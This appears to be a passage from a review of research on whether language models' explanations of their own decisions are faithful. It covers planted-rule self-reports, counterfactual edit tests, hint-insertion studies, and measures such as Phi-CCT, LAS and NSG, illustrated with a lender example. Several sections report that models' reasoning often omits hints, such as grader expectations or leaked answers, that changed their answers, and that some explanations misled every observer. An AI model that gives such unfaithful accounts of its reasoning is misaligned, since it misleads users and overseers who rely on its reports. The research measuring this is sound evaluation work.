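The source of the report matters more when the rule changes. Suppose a lender retrains its model on recent decisions, and the weight on debt goes from −80 to −20. If the report comes from a separately stored belief, the model could keep reporting −80. The lender could catch this by estimating the weights from a new sample of decisions, as the researchers did, but then it would no longer need the report. Self-reports are most useful when nobody can make that check, and in those cases the user has to rely on the report being connected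 to how the model decides.

### From planted rules to ordinary ones

Plunkett and colleagues' rules add up five weighted attributes. Most models learn their rules from large amounts of ordinary data, and those rules may be harder to report. For example, a lender's model might count debt heavily only when income is low, which a single fixed weight for debt could not express.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function, apparently because the code named its parameters "max" and "min". The error almost disappeared when the parameters had other names. The researchers collected thousands of such cases and trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behaviour. They trained one copy of each model on about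 24,000 examples of that model's own behaviour, and a separate copy on the same number of examples of the other model's behaviour.

Training helped each model predict its own ordinary behaviour more accurately, but the other model, trained on the same examples, learned to predict it equally well. Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on hint questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it may take more data to appear when the behaviour is so varied.

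*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds that a model's own explanations help other language models predict its behaviour more than a different model's explanations do. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, cites a study in which models predicted their own "temperature" no better than another model's. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

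## Editing the input to test the stated reason

Planting a known rule requires training the model, which most users cannot do. But anyone who can send inputs to a system and read its outputs can edit whatever the explanation names and see whether the decision changes. If a lender's system gives "too much existing debt" as the reason for denying an application, the lender can lower the debt figure in the application and resubmit it.

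### Three forms of explanation

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) designed tests of this kind for three forms of explanation a user might request from a language model.

| What the user requests | Edited input | The explanation passes if |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the words that mattered most | The text with the listed words blacked out | The model can no longer decide, and answers "unknown" |
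| A copy of the text with those words blacked out | The model's own copy | The model can no longer decide, and answers "unknown" |
| A minimal rewrite that would reverse the decision | The model's rewrite | The decision changes as requested |

In one example, researchers asked Llama 2 70B whether a biology graduate was a good fit for a senior software engineering job, and it answered "no". They then asked for an edit of at most five words that would change the answer. The model replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. When the researchers submitted the edited résumé in a new session, the answer was "yes". They needed a new session because a model that still has the request for a "yes" in its input might answer "yes" for that reason alone.

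Madsen and colleagues tested five models on film reviews, two sets of questions about short stories (bAbI-1 and MCTest), and pairs of texts where the model had to judge whether one implied the other. Rewrites from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B were faithful only for film reviews, and Falcon's were poor on every task. Word lists from Llama 2 70B were faithful only for the text pairs and for bAbI-1, whose questions depend on very few words. For film reviews, Mistral's lists were far better than any other model's. Llama 2 70B did about equally well at listing words and blacking them out, but Falcon 40B was much better at blacking them out in film reviews and MCTest stories. For film reviews, the most faithful form was a rewrite for Llama 2, a list for Mistral and a blacked-out copy for Falcon 40B.

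An explanation can pass these tests without identifying what mattered to the model's decision. One reviewer called a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly awful, partly because of the lead character's Irish accent. Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, but it replaced nearly every sentence with praise. The model then classified the new text as positive, so the explanation passed. The rewrite showed that the model could write a positive review, but not which complaint had made the original negative. A model could also pass by blacking out the whole text, although the researchers did not see this happen.

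Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made the tests stricter by letting the model list, black out or replace only one word. An explanation passed if the edit changed the decision. These are the pass rates for Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2, before the researchers trained it to do better.

| Task | List one word | Black out one word | Replace one word |
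|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 14.0% | 11.0% | 30.3% |
| Comparing two sentences | 17.7% | 31.7% | 24.3% |
| Sorting news by topic | 18.5% | 14.9% | 4.9% |

The highest possible score on such a test may be well below 100%. Doi and colleagues also blacked out each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence. In a sample of 1,000 sentiment cases, blacking out that word changed the decision only 30% of the time. The 14% for listed words is therefore about half of what was achievable.

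Newer models are much better at rewriting. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models released in 2024 on film reviews and on sentence pairs from *e-SNLI*. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of rewrites that reversed the decision.

| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
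| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Each doubling of model size came with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Some of this may be because larger models write more convincing reviews of the opposite kind, not because they identify the reasons for their own decisions more accurately. But the larger models also made a greater share of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence for the original label.

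Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the model to list the decisive words first and then change only those. In 15 of 20 comparisons, this gave the edits that best matched the human evidence. Their figures only partly support their conclusion that listing the words made explanations look better but less faithful. The share of successful rewrites fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models, but averaged over all models and both tasks, it was 63% with the list and 62% without it.

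The form a user requests therefore affects measured faithfulness, but no form is best for every model and task. Scores are hard to compare across forms because a list passes only if the model no longer reaches the same decision without the listed words, whereas a rewrite can pass even if it changes far more than necessary. Listing one word should be equivalent to blacking out one word, since choosing the same word gives the same edited text. Tulu's scores for the two forms still differed by 14 points on sentence pairs, but Doi and colleagues discarded replies in the wrong format, so the two scores may cover different cases. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found that Madsen and colleagues' measure and another recent one can give substantially different results for the same model's explanations. A lender should therefore test the form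 of explanation it plans to give applicants, using its own model and its own kind of case.

### Adding a word

Free-text explanations may not name any particular words to remove. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead inserted words into the input, looked for insertions that changed the decision, and checked whether the new explanation mentioned them.

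In one pair from *e-SNLI*, the first sentence described a man in a black suit and the second "a tall person in a suit". When the researchers changed the second to "a blue suit", the model's label changed from "neutral" to "contradiction". That makes sense, since the suit was black, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", had nothing to do with colour.

The researchers tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, as well as text from a second model they had trained to change the label. These are the results for one of their joint models on e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, a dataset in which the task is to identify which of two sentences defies common sense.

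| Dataset | Cases where an insertion changed the decision | Share of those where the explanation omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| *e-SNLI* | 65.0% | 53.3% |
| CoS-E | 59.9% | 85.3% |
| ComVE | 61.1% | 78.9% |

These figures do not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use, because the researchers were searching for failures. A longer search would probably have found more. An inserted word can also act indirectly, by changing how the model interprets other words. Atanasova and colleagues argue that the explanation should mention the word even then, because adding it changed the decision.

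They also turned explanations into new inputs to test whether the stated reasons were enough to produce the decision. One model labelled a pair of sentences "neutral", with the explanation that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it labelled the first sentence as implying the second. About a fifth of the *e-SNLI* explanations that the researchers could convert this way led to a different label.

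### Adding a hint

Other researchers insert a hint about the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added misleading cues to prompts, such as a pattern in where the correct answers appeared in the examples. The cues changed models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

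Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted it as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
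| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that the new judge was more lenient.

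The result depends heavily on what counts as a mention. Young also used a keyword search, followed by a panel of three models for unclear cases. The reasoning acknowledged the professor's opinion 97.3% of the time by this method, rather than 53.9%. A keyword search counts any reference to the professor, including one that dismisses the professor's view.

A user who reads only the final answer may miss a mention of the hint that appears in the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A lender whose system hides its reasoning from applicants should therefore test the text that applicants receive.

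*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned hints more often than ordinary models did, though the results varied widely between hints. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested influence from the reasoning itself by inserting thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into a model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the influence of plausible thoughts 35.3% of the time and of extreme thoughts 5.1% of the time.

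Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. To test this, they generated many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra responses made little difference when the hint was in metadata or visual marks.

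The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, because if each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent responses would include at least one mention 89% of the time. An applicant usually gets one explanation, so the 13% is the relevant figure for her. The distinction between incomplete and false explanations is still useful. "Too much existing debt" could be a true part of the reason for a denial even if a note in the file also influenced it. But if she would have been approved without the note, omitting it could mislead her as badly as giving a false reason.

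### Mentioning only what matters

A model could pass every insertion test by repeating its whole input in the explanation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore also counts insertions that did not change the decision. Its measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it.

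| | Explanation mentions the edit | Explanation omits the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit changed the decision | 30 | 20 |
| Edit did not change the decision | 10 | 40 |

With a and b as the numbers in the top row and c and d as those in the bottom row,

Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

= (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) ≈ 0.41

Atanasova and colleagues' test uses only the top row, where the explanation mentions 30 of the 50 influential edits, or 60%. A system that mentioned every edit would score 100% on that test, but its Phi-CCT numerator would be 50 × 0 − 0 × 50 = 0. The denominator would also be zero, so the correlation is strictly undefined, and researchers treat it as zero. Mentioning a random 80% of edits also gives a score of zero, since 40 × 10 − 10 × 40 = 0. A system gets a positive score only if it mentions influential edits more often than other edits.

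*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had Phi-CCT scores near zero before being trained to score higher. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger and more accurate models generally scored higher.

Phi-CCT also depends on how often edits change decisions. In the loan example, the system mentions 60% of influential edits and 20% of the others. If it kept those rates but only 10 of 1,000 edits were influential, it would mention six influential edits and 198 others, and its score would fall from 0.41 to 0.10. Real tests can be this unbalanced. In ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the decisions of Qwen2.5 72B.

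As a result, the length a user requests affects the score. Qwen2.5 72B scored higher when Siegel and colleagues asked it for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones, largely because the concise ones mentioned fewer irrelevant insertions. To correct for this, they propose another measure, F-AUROC, which combines a model's results across several requested lengths and does not depend on how rare influential edits are. It ranges from 0.5, for explanations that give no information about which edits mattered, to 1.

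All these counts depend on detecting mentions correctly. Siegel and colleagues search for the inserted word or a form of it, so they miss synonyms and would count as a mention an explanation that names the word only to call it irrelevant.

### Changes that do not reverse the decision

An edit can affect a system strongly without changing its decision. Suppose a lender's model gives an application a 90% probability of approval, and adding a missed payment lowers that to 55%. The decision is still "approve", so under Phi-CCT the missed payment counts as having no influence. Another edit might lower the probability only from 51% to 49%, but it would count as influential because it reverses the decision.

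Siegel and colleagues compare Phi-CCT with an earlier measure, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), which uses the size of the shift in the model's answer probabilities:

shift = ½ Σ |p_after(y) − p_before(y)|

The sum runs over all possible decisions y. The missed payment has a shift of 0.35, and the other edit has a shift of 0.02. CCT is the correlation between these shifts and whether the explanation mentions each edit.

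In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5 72B had to judge whether an older man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe the building, it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of the added word.

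The two measures usually agree. Differences in Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT across models, datasets and prompts. Phi-CCT is also easier to use because some companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. The size of the shift matters more to a lender that wants to know what brought an approved applicant close to denial.

### Unnatural edits and multiple reasons

Edited inputs may differ from anything the system normally receives. Lowering an applicant's debt to zero while leaving her large monthly repayments unchanged makes the application contradictory, so the system's response may be poor evidence of how it treats real applicants. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that unnatural text can cause a language model to refuse a task, and that text written by a model may contain hidden patterns that affect its decisions.

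Researchers can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Madsen and colleagues told the models that words might be missing, and found that this instruction barely affected Llama 2 70B's accuracy on the original texts. Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate how natural their insertions were and kept the top 5%, after finding that many in the top 20% still read badly. Comparing pairs of real cases avoids artificial text, but the pairs may differ in several ways at once.

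Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models sometimes still assign a sentiment to a text after someone has removed every word that expresses one. They see this as a reason to distrust such tests, but acknowledge that it can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. If the decision stays the same without the words the explanation cites, the model may have relied on something else.

The system may also have had more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a lender's system denies anyone with high debt or a recent missed payment, and an applicant has both. The system gives her debt as the reason. Lowering the debt does not change the decision, so the explanation fails the test, even though the debt alone was enough to deny her. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in insertion tests, where adding a second sufficient reason has little effect.

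The lender can test whether high debt is ever enough for a denial by adding it to an application that the system would otherwise approve. The lender can also remove several possible reasons together, though ten items on an application form give 1,023 combinations to test.

### Answers that change without an edit

In all these tests, researchers attribute a changed decision to the edit. But a language model's answers can vary between identical runs, so Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive.

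Suppose a lender submits 1,000 applications to an AI system twice without changing anything, and 10% of the decisions differ. It then adds a note to each application, and 12% of the decisions differ from the originals. If the note doesn't affect the random variation, about 100 of the 120 changes would have happened anyway, and the note caused about 20. If the system's explanations mentioned the note only when it changed the decision, about 20 of the 120 would mention it. An insertion test would count the other 100, or 83%, as unfaithful, although all 120 were faithful.

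Random variation can also make explanations look better than they are. If the edit was meant to reverse the decision, the lender would count 120 successful explanations, although the edit caused only about 20 of the changes. Even those 20 are uncertain, because a gap of two percentage points could easily arise by chance with 1,000 applications.

Siegel and colleagues, Young, and Kalyvas and colleagues all set the temperature to zero. This removes most of the random variation, but a lender needs to know how its own system behaves, and that system may run at a higher temperature. A better approach is to run both versions of each application many times and compare how often the system denies them. If it denies an application in 96 of 100 runs before the edit and 40 after, the edit clearly mattered. If the numbers are 52 and 55, there is little evidence that it did. Repeated runs also let the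 lender estimate the answer probabilities when the model's developer does not reveal them.

The lender should also try edits that ought to make no difference, such as a new reference number, because repeating the same input does not show how sensitive the system is to trivial changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer. If trivial edits change 11% of decisions, adding the note, which changed 12%, had hardly more effect than they did.

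## Whether the explanation helps an observer predict the next decision

People often use an explanation to predict what a system will do next. An applicant rejected for "too much existing debt" expects the lender to approve her once she has paid some of it off. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe simulatability, a measure of how much explanations improve such predictions, as an observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. If an observer predicts 70% of decisions from the applications alone and 79% after reading the explanations too, the gain is nine percentage points. The observers in early studies were people, but many researchers now use language models, which can make thousands of predictions cheaply.

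### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can help an observer predict a decision just by restating it. Anyone who reads "we cannot offer this applicant a loan" will predict a denial, but will learn nothing about why. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that even explanations written by people usually reveal the answer. A model could work out the answer from the explanation alone for about 85% of the explanations in the CoS-E dataset and 97% of those in e-SNLI. The researchers don't see this as a fault, because a good reason often points to one decision, but it makes a gain in prediction accuracy hard to interpret.

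Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), works as follows:

1. Train an observer model to predict the decisions, randomly hiding either the input or the explanation so that it learns to use each alone as well as both together.
2. Put each case in the "leaking" group if the observer predicts the decision correctly from the explanation alone, and in the "non-leaking" group if it does not.
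3. Within each group, subtract the observer's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with both.
4. Average the two differences, giving each group equal weight.

Suppose a lender tests 100 explanations, of which 90 leak.

| Group | Cases | Correct from application alone | Correct from application and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 63 (70%) | 90 (100%) | +30 points |
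| Non-leaking | 10 | 7 (70%) | 6 (60%) | −10 points |

The simple gain is 26 points, because accuracy rises from 70% to 96%. LAS is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points.

The adjustment greatly changed the results for *e-SNLI*. One joint model wrote each explanation after choosing its label. The observer predicted 99.97% of its labels, but its LAS was only 4.3 points, about the same as for human-written explanations. Another joint model wrote its explanations without using its label. The observer predicted 93.7% of its labels, but its LAS was −15.8 points because the explanations that didn't leak the label tended to mislead the observer.

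LAS only partly corrects for leakage. Leaking explanations still count for half of the score, and they get credit whenever the observer could not predict the decision from the input alone. If a system restated its decision every time, the non-leaking group would be empty and LAS would be undefined.

Asking the observer to predict a different case largely avoids the problem. The observer sees one application and the decision on it, then predicts the decision on a similar application. An explanation that only restates the first decision doesn't help, because the observer already knows it. The explanation has to indicate whether the differences between the two applications affect the decision.

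Observers can still find shortcuts when they predict new cases. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new texts. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Given only the names of the classes, observers scored above 70% on several datasets. They had evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, and explanations added little to their scores.

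The researchers then replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that observers would need the explanations. The highest-scoring explanation was a dummy that revealed what each label stood for, such as "surgeon", but nothing about how the classifier worked.

### Predicting the answer to a similar question

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets. Five contain real records on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income and a bank's marketing campaign. The sixth contains synthetic records of employees who might leave a company, and the seventh contains computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars.

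In the first six datasets, the two records in a pair differed in at most two features. Choosing pairs from existing records avoids many of the contradictions that artificial edits create. When the researchers tried an earlier editing method on the breast cancer data, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

The model being tested answered a question about the first case and explained its answer. An observer then predicted the model's answer about the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. Five language models served as observers, and the researchers averaged their results.

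The same gain is harder to achieve when observers already predict well. The researchers therefore divide it by the largest gain possible, which gives Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, they deliver 9 of the 30 percentage points of possible improvement, so NSG is 0.30. Going from 90% to 93% gives the same score. A score of 1 means observers predict every answer correctly with the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations make predictions worse.

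The table shows eight of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
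| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped an observer predict the next decision, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Larger models did not always do better. Scores rose steadily with size among the six Qwen models, but Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, had the highest score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 33.8%.

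How much the explanations helped depended more on the subject than on which of the better models gave them. Average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the self-driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so observers would have predicted its decisions better without its explanations. A lender could not rely on a good average from medical records when judging explanations of loan decisions.

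The form of the explanation also mattered. For the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user helped observers more than the model's written reasoning, which was about five times as long. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that explanations built from the most important sentences of a text helped prediction much more than those built from single words. Using three sentences instead of one raised the gain from about 14 to 17 points.

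### Explanations borrowed from another model

These gains might arise because any sensible explanation helps an observer, even one from someone who knew nothing about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family and excluded observers related to either model.

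| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, while Claude's focused on her pay and position being low for her age and education. For a second employee, who had a higher degree and had been at the company longer, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude that she would leave. All five observers correctly predicted both models' answers about the second employee when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

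Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. A model's own explanations helped predict its decisions better than another model's explanations did. This advantage was statistically clear in every family, including Gemma, whose models do not write out reasoning before they answer. But another model's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the predictive value came from information that a capable outsider could also supply.

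Without explanations, observers too often expected the second answer to differ from the first, and some of the benefit came from correcting this mistake. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. Observers that were more accurate without explanations gained less from them. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, and Qwen3-32B's from 65.0% to 76.9%.

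### Explanations that misled every observer

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these "highly misleading". An explanation can meet this definition even if the observers would have been wrong without it, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

In one example, a self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier, killing four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. The researchers then put the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Under the stated principle, the car should still have continued, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, after citing a "principle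 of not taking active measures" to cause direct harm.

Each model answered each question only once, so chance could have affected either pair of answers. But randomness does not explain most of the failures overall. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well an observer would do by always predicting each model's most common answer. That observer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, more than twice what the explanations achieved.

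In the income data, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but about equally common whether or not they differed in race, sex or age. This is evidence against what the dilemma might suggest, that models mainly misreport the influence of gender or race.

### Whether people predict better

The observers in Mayne and colleagues' study were all language models, and people may benefit much less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a variation of each question. For example, volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predicted its answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car.

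Explanations raised participants' prediction accuracy only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4% (an NSG of about 5%), and with so few participants, that gain could be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

The volunteers' comments help explain the result. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. They did badly when the new question changed a condition the explanation did not mention, or when a persuasive detail distracted them. For example, one volunteer changed a correct prediction about police officers to an incorrect one after reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs.

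Hong and Roth also used two language models as observers. Explanations improved the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15, averaged over explanations from three models. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, which is a good reason not to use results from language models to estimate how much people would learn.

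In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate explanations help people predict an AI's decisions. They showed 200 participants jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap was meant to highlight that stretch. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the rule and could make the heatmap wrong by a chosen amount. Each participant practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

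| Overlap between the heatmap and the stretch that mattered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants' predictions were clearly less accurate at 70% overlap than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was too uncertain to interpret. With perfect heatmaps, some participants predicted very well and others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Inaccurate explanations can therefore prevent people from learning a rule, and some people may not learn it even from accurate ones.

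When Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI used, some who had accurately predicted its decisions described the wrong one.

Following a model's written reasoning is even harder. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people reasoning that two models had written while solving simple maths problems. The researchers had deleted earlier sentences one at a time and checked whether the model then wrote a different sentence later. Participants chose which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when deleted. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

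In one problem, the model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, not on the sentence that gave the length of the sprint. This test concerns the wording of the next sentence, and the models solved every problem correctly, so people might still have predicted the final answers. But the test shows that readers can follow the apparent logic of a text and be wrong about which parts influenced the model.

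### Liking, trust and usefulness

Many studies of explanations do not test people's predictions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who mark brief arousals in sleep recordings. Their average trust rating was 8.8 for an AI that explained its markings, 7.3 for one that did not, and 8.4 for their own unaided scoring. At least one participant performed poorly and expressed trust that the researchers considered misplaced.

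In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians to assess three types of explanation for ten real patients who had lost consciousness. One type named the features that favoured the diagnosis, another described what would have led to a different diagnosis, and the third gave reasons for ruling out the alternatives. The physicians' opinions are useful for choosing a format, but they can't show which type describes the model best.

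For the study's first type of explanation, the researchers used LIME to find the two features that mattered most to the model. If medical experts did not consider one of them relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with one that mattered less to the model but that the experts did consider relevant. This swap would tend to make an explanation more convincing to a physician but less faithful to the model.

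People may rate an explanation highly even if it does little to help an observer predict a system's decisions. Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations for 200 cases from each of two datasets. The ratings had little relationship to how much an explanation helped the observer model predict. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

Participants in Baer and colleagues' study rated the explanations they had seen, and those ratings tracked their prediction accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. The ratings were therefore least informative about understanding when the explanations were wrong. A lender that surveyed its applicants would not know whether its explanations were correct, so it could not tell whether the ratings reflected understanding.

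Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used language models to judge explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. Explanations of this kind had scored at least 4 out of 5 for quality in earlier work. In one task, the judges estimated how wrong each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the data behind the explanation and 39.2% when they also read the explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. In a test with placebo explanations, the mere presence of text raised the judges' confidence. Explanations also made the judges worse at spotting unreliable forecasts for unusual inputs. Because no people took part, these results are more a warning about how researchers evaluate explanations than evidence about how users respond to them.

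### What good predictions show

Ratings cannot show that an explanation contains useful information about the model's behaviour, but improved predictions can. A false explanation can still improve predictions if the reason it gives usually occurs alongside the real one.

An explanation can get a high NSG even when it names something the model ignores. The lender's model decides only from credit inquiries but gives "high debt" as its reason. For 950 of the 1,000 applicants described earlier, judging by debt gives the same decision as judging by inquiries. An observer who believes the explanation will predict a denial for everyone with high debt, and will be right 95% of the time. If she was right 70% of the time without the explanation, NSG is 0.25 / 0.30, or about 83%, which is more than twice the highest score in Mayne and colleagues' study.

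Whether the test detects a false explanation depends on which cases it uses. Suppose a lender's system decides based on credit inquiries, but its explanation cites debt. An observer who relies on that explanation will predict correctly when two applicants differ in both debt and inquiries, but will be wrong every time they differ only in debt. Pairs taken from real records are more likely to differ in both, because correlated features tend to differ together. A lender that wants to know whether paying off debt would help an applicant therefore needs pairs that differ only in debt, even if it has to construct some of them.

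An explanation that lets an observer predict every decision may not describe the steps behind it, as with the sorting algorithms that return the same list. A faithful explanation can also fail to help an observer predict decisions. Suppose a lender's system adds up 40 weighted items and gives each applicant the complete formula. Most applicants would predict no better than before, so NSG would be close to zero. A spreadsheet given the same formula could predict every decision, so NSG would be 1. Because the score depends on both the explanation and the observer, a lender should measure it with the people who will receive the explanation.

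## Building systems that decide from their explanations

The tests described so far check whether a finished system's explanations are connected to its decisions. Designers can also build in that connection by making the system decide from the explanation alone. For example, one model could read a loan application and output "too much existing debt", and a second model could decide based only on those words. The explanation cannot be unrelated to the decision, because the second model receives nothing else.

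The explanation can still be false, because the design ensures only that the decision follows from the stated reason. If the first model writes "too much existing debt" whenever an applicant has many credit inquiries, regardless of their debt, paying off the debt changes neither the explanation nor the decision.

### Pipelines

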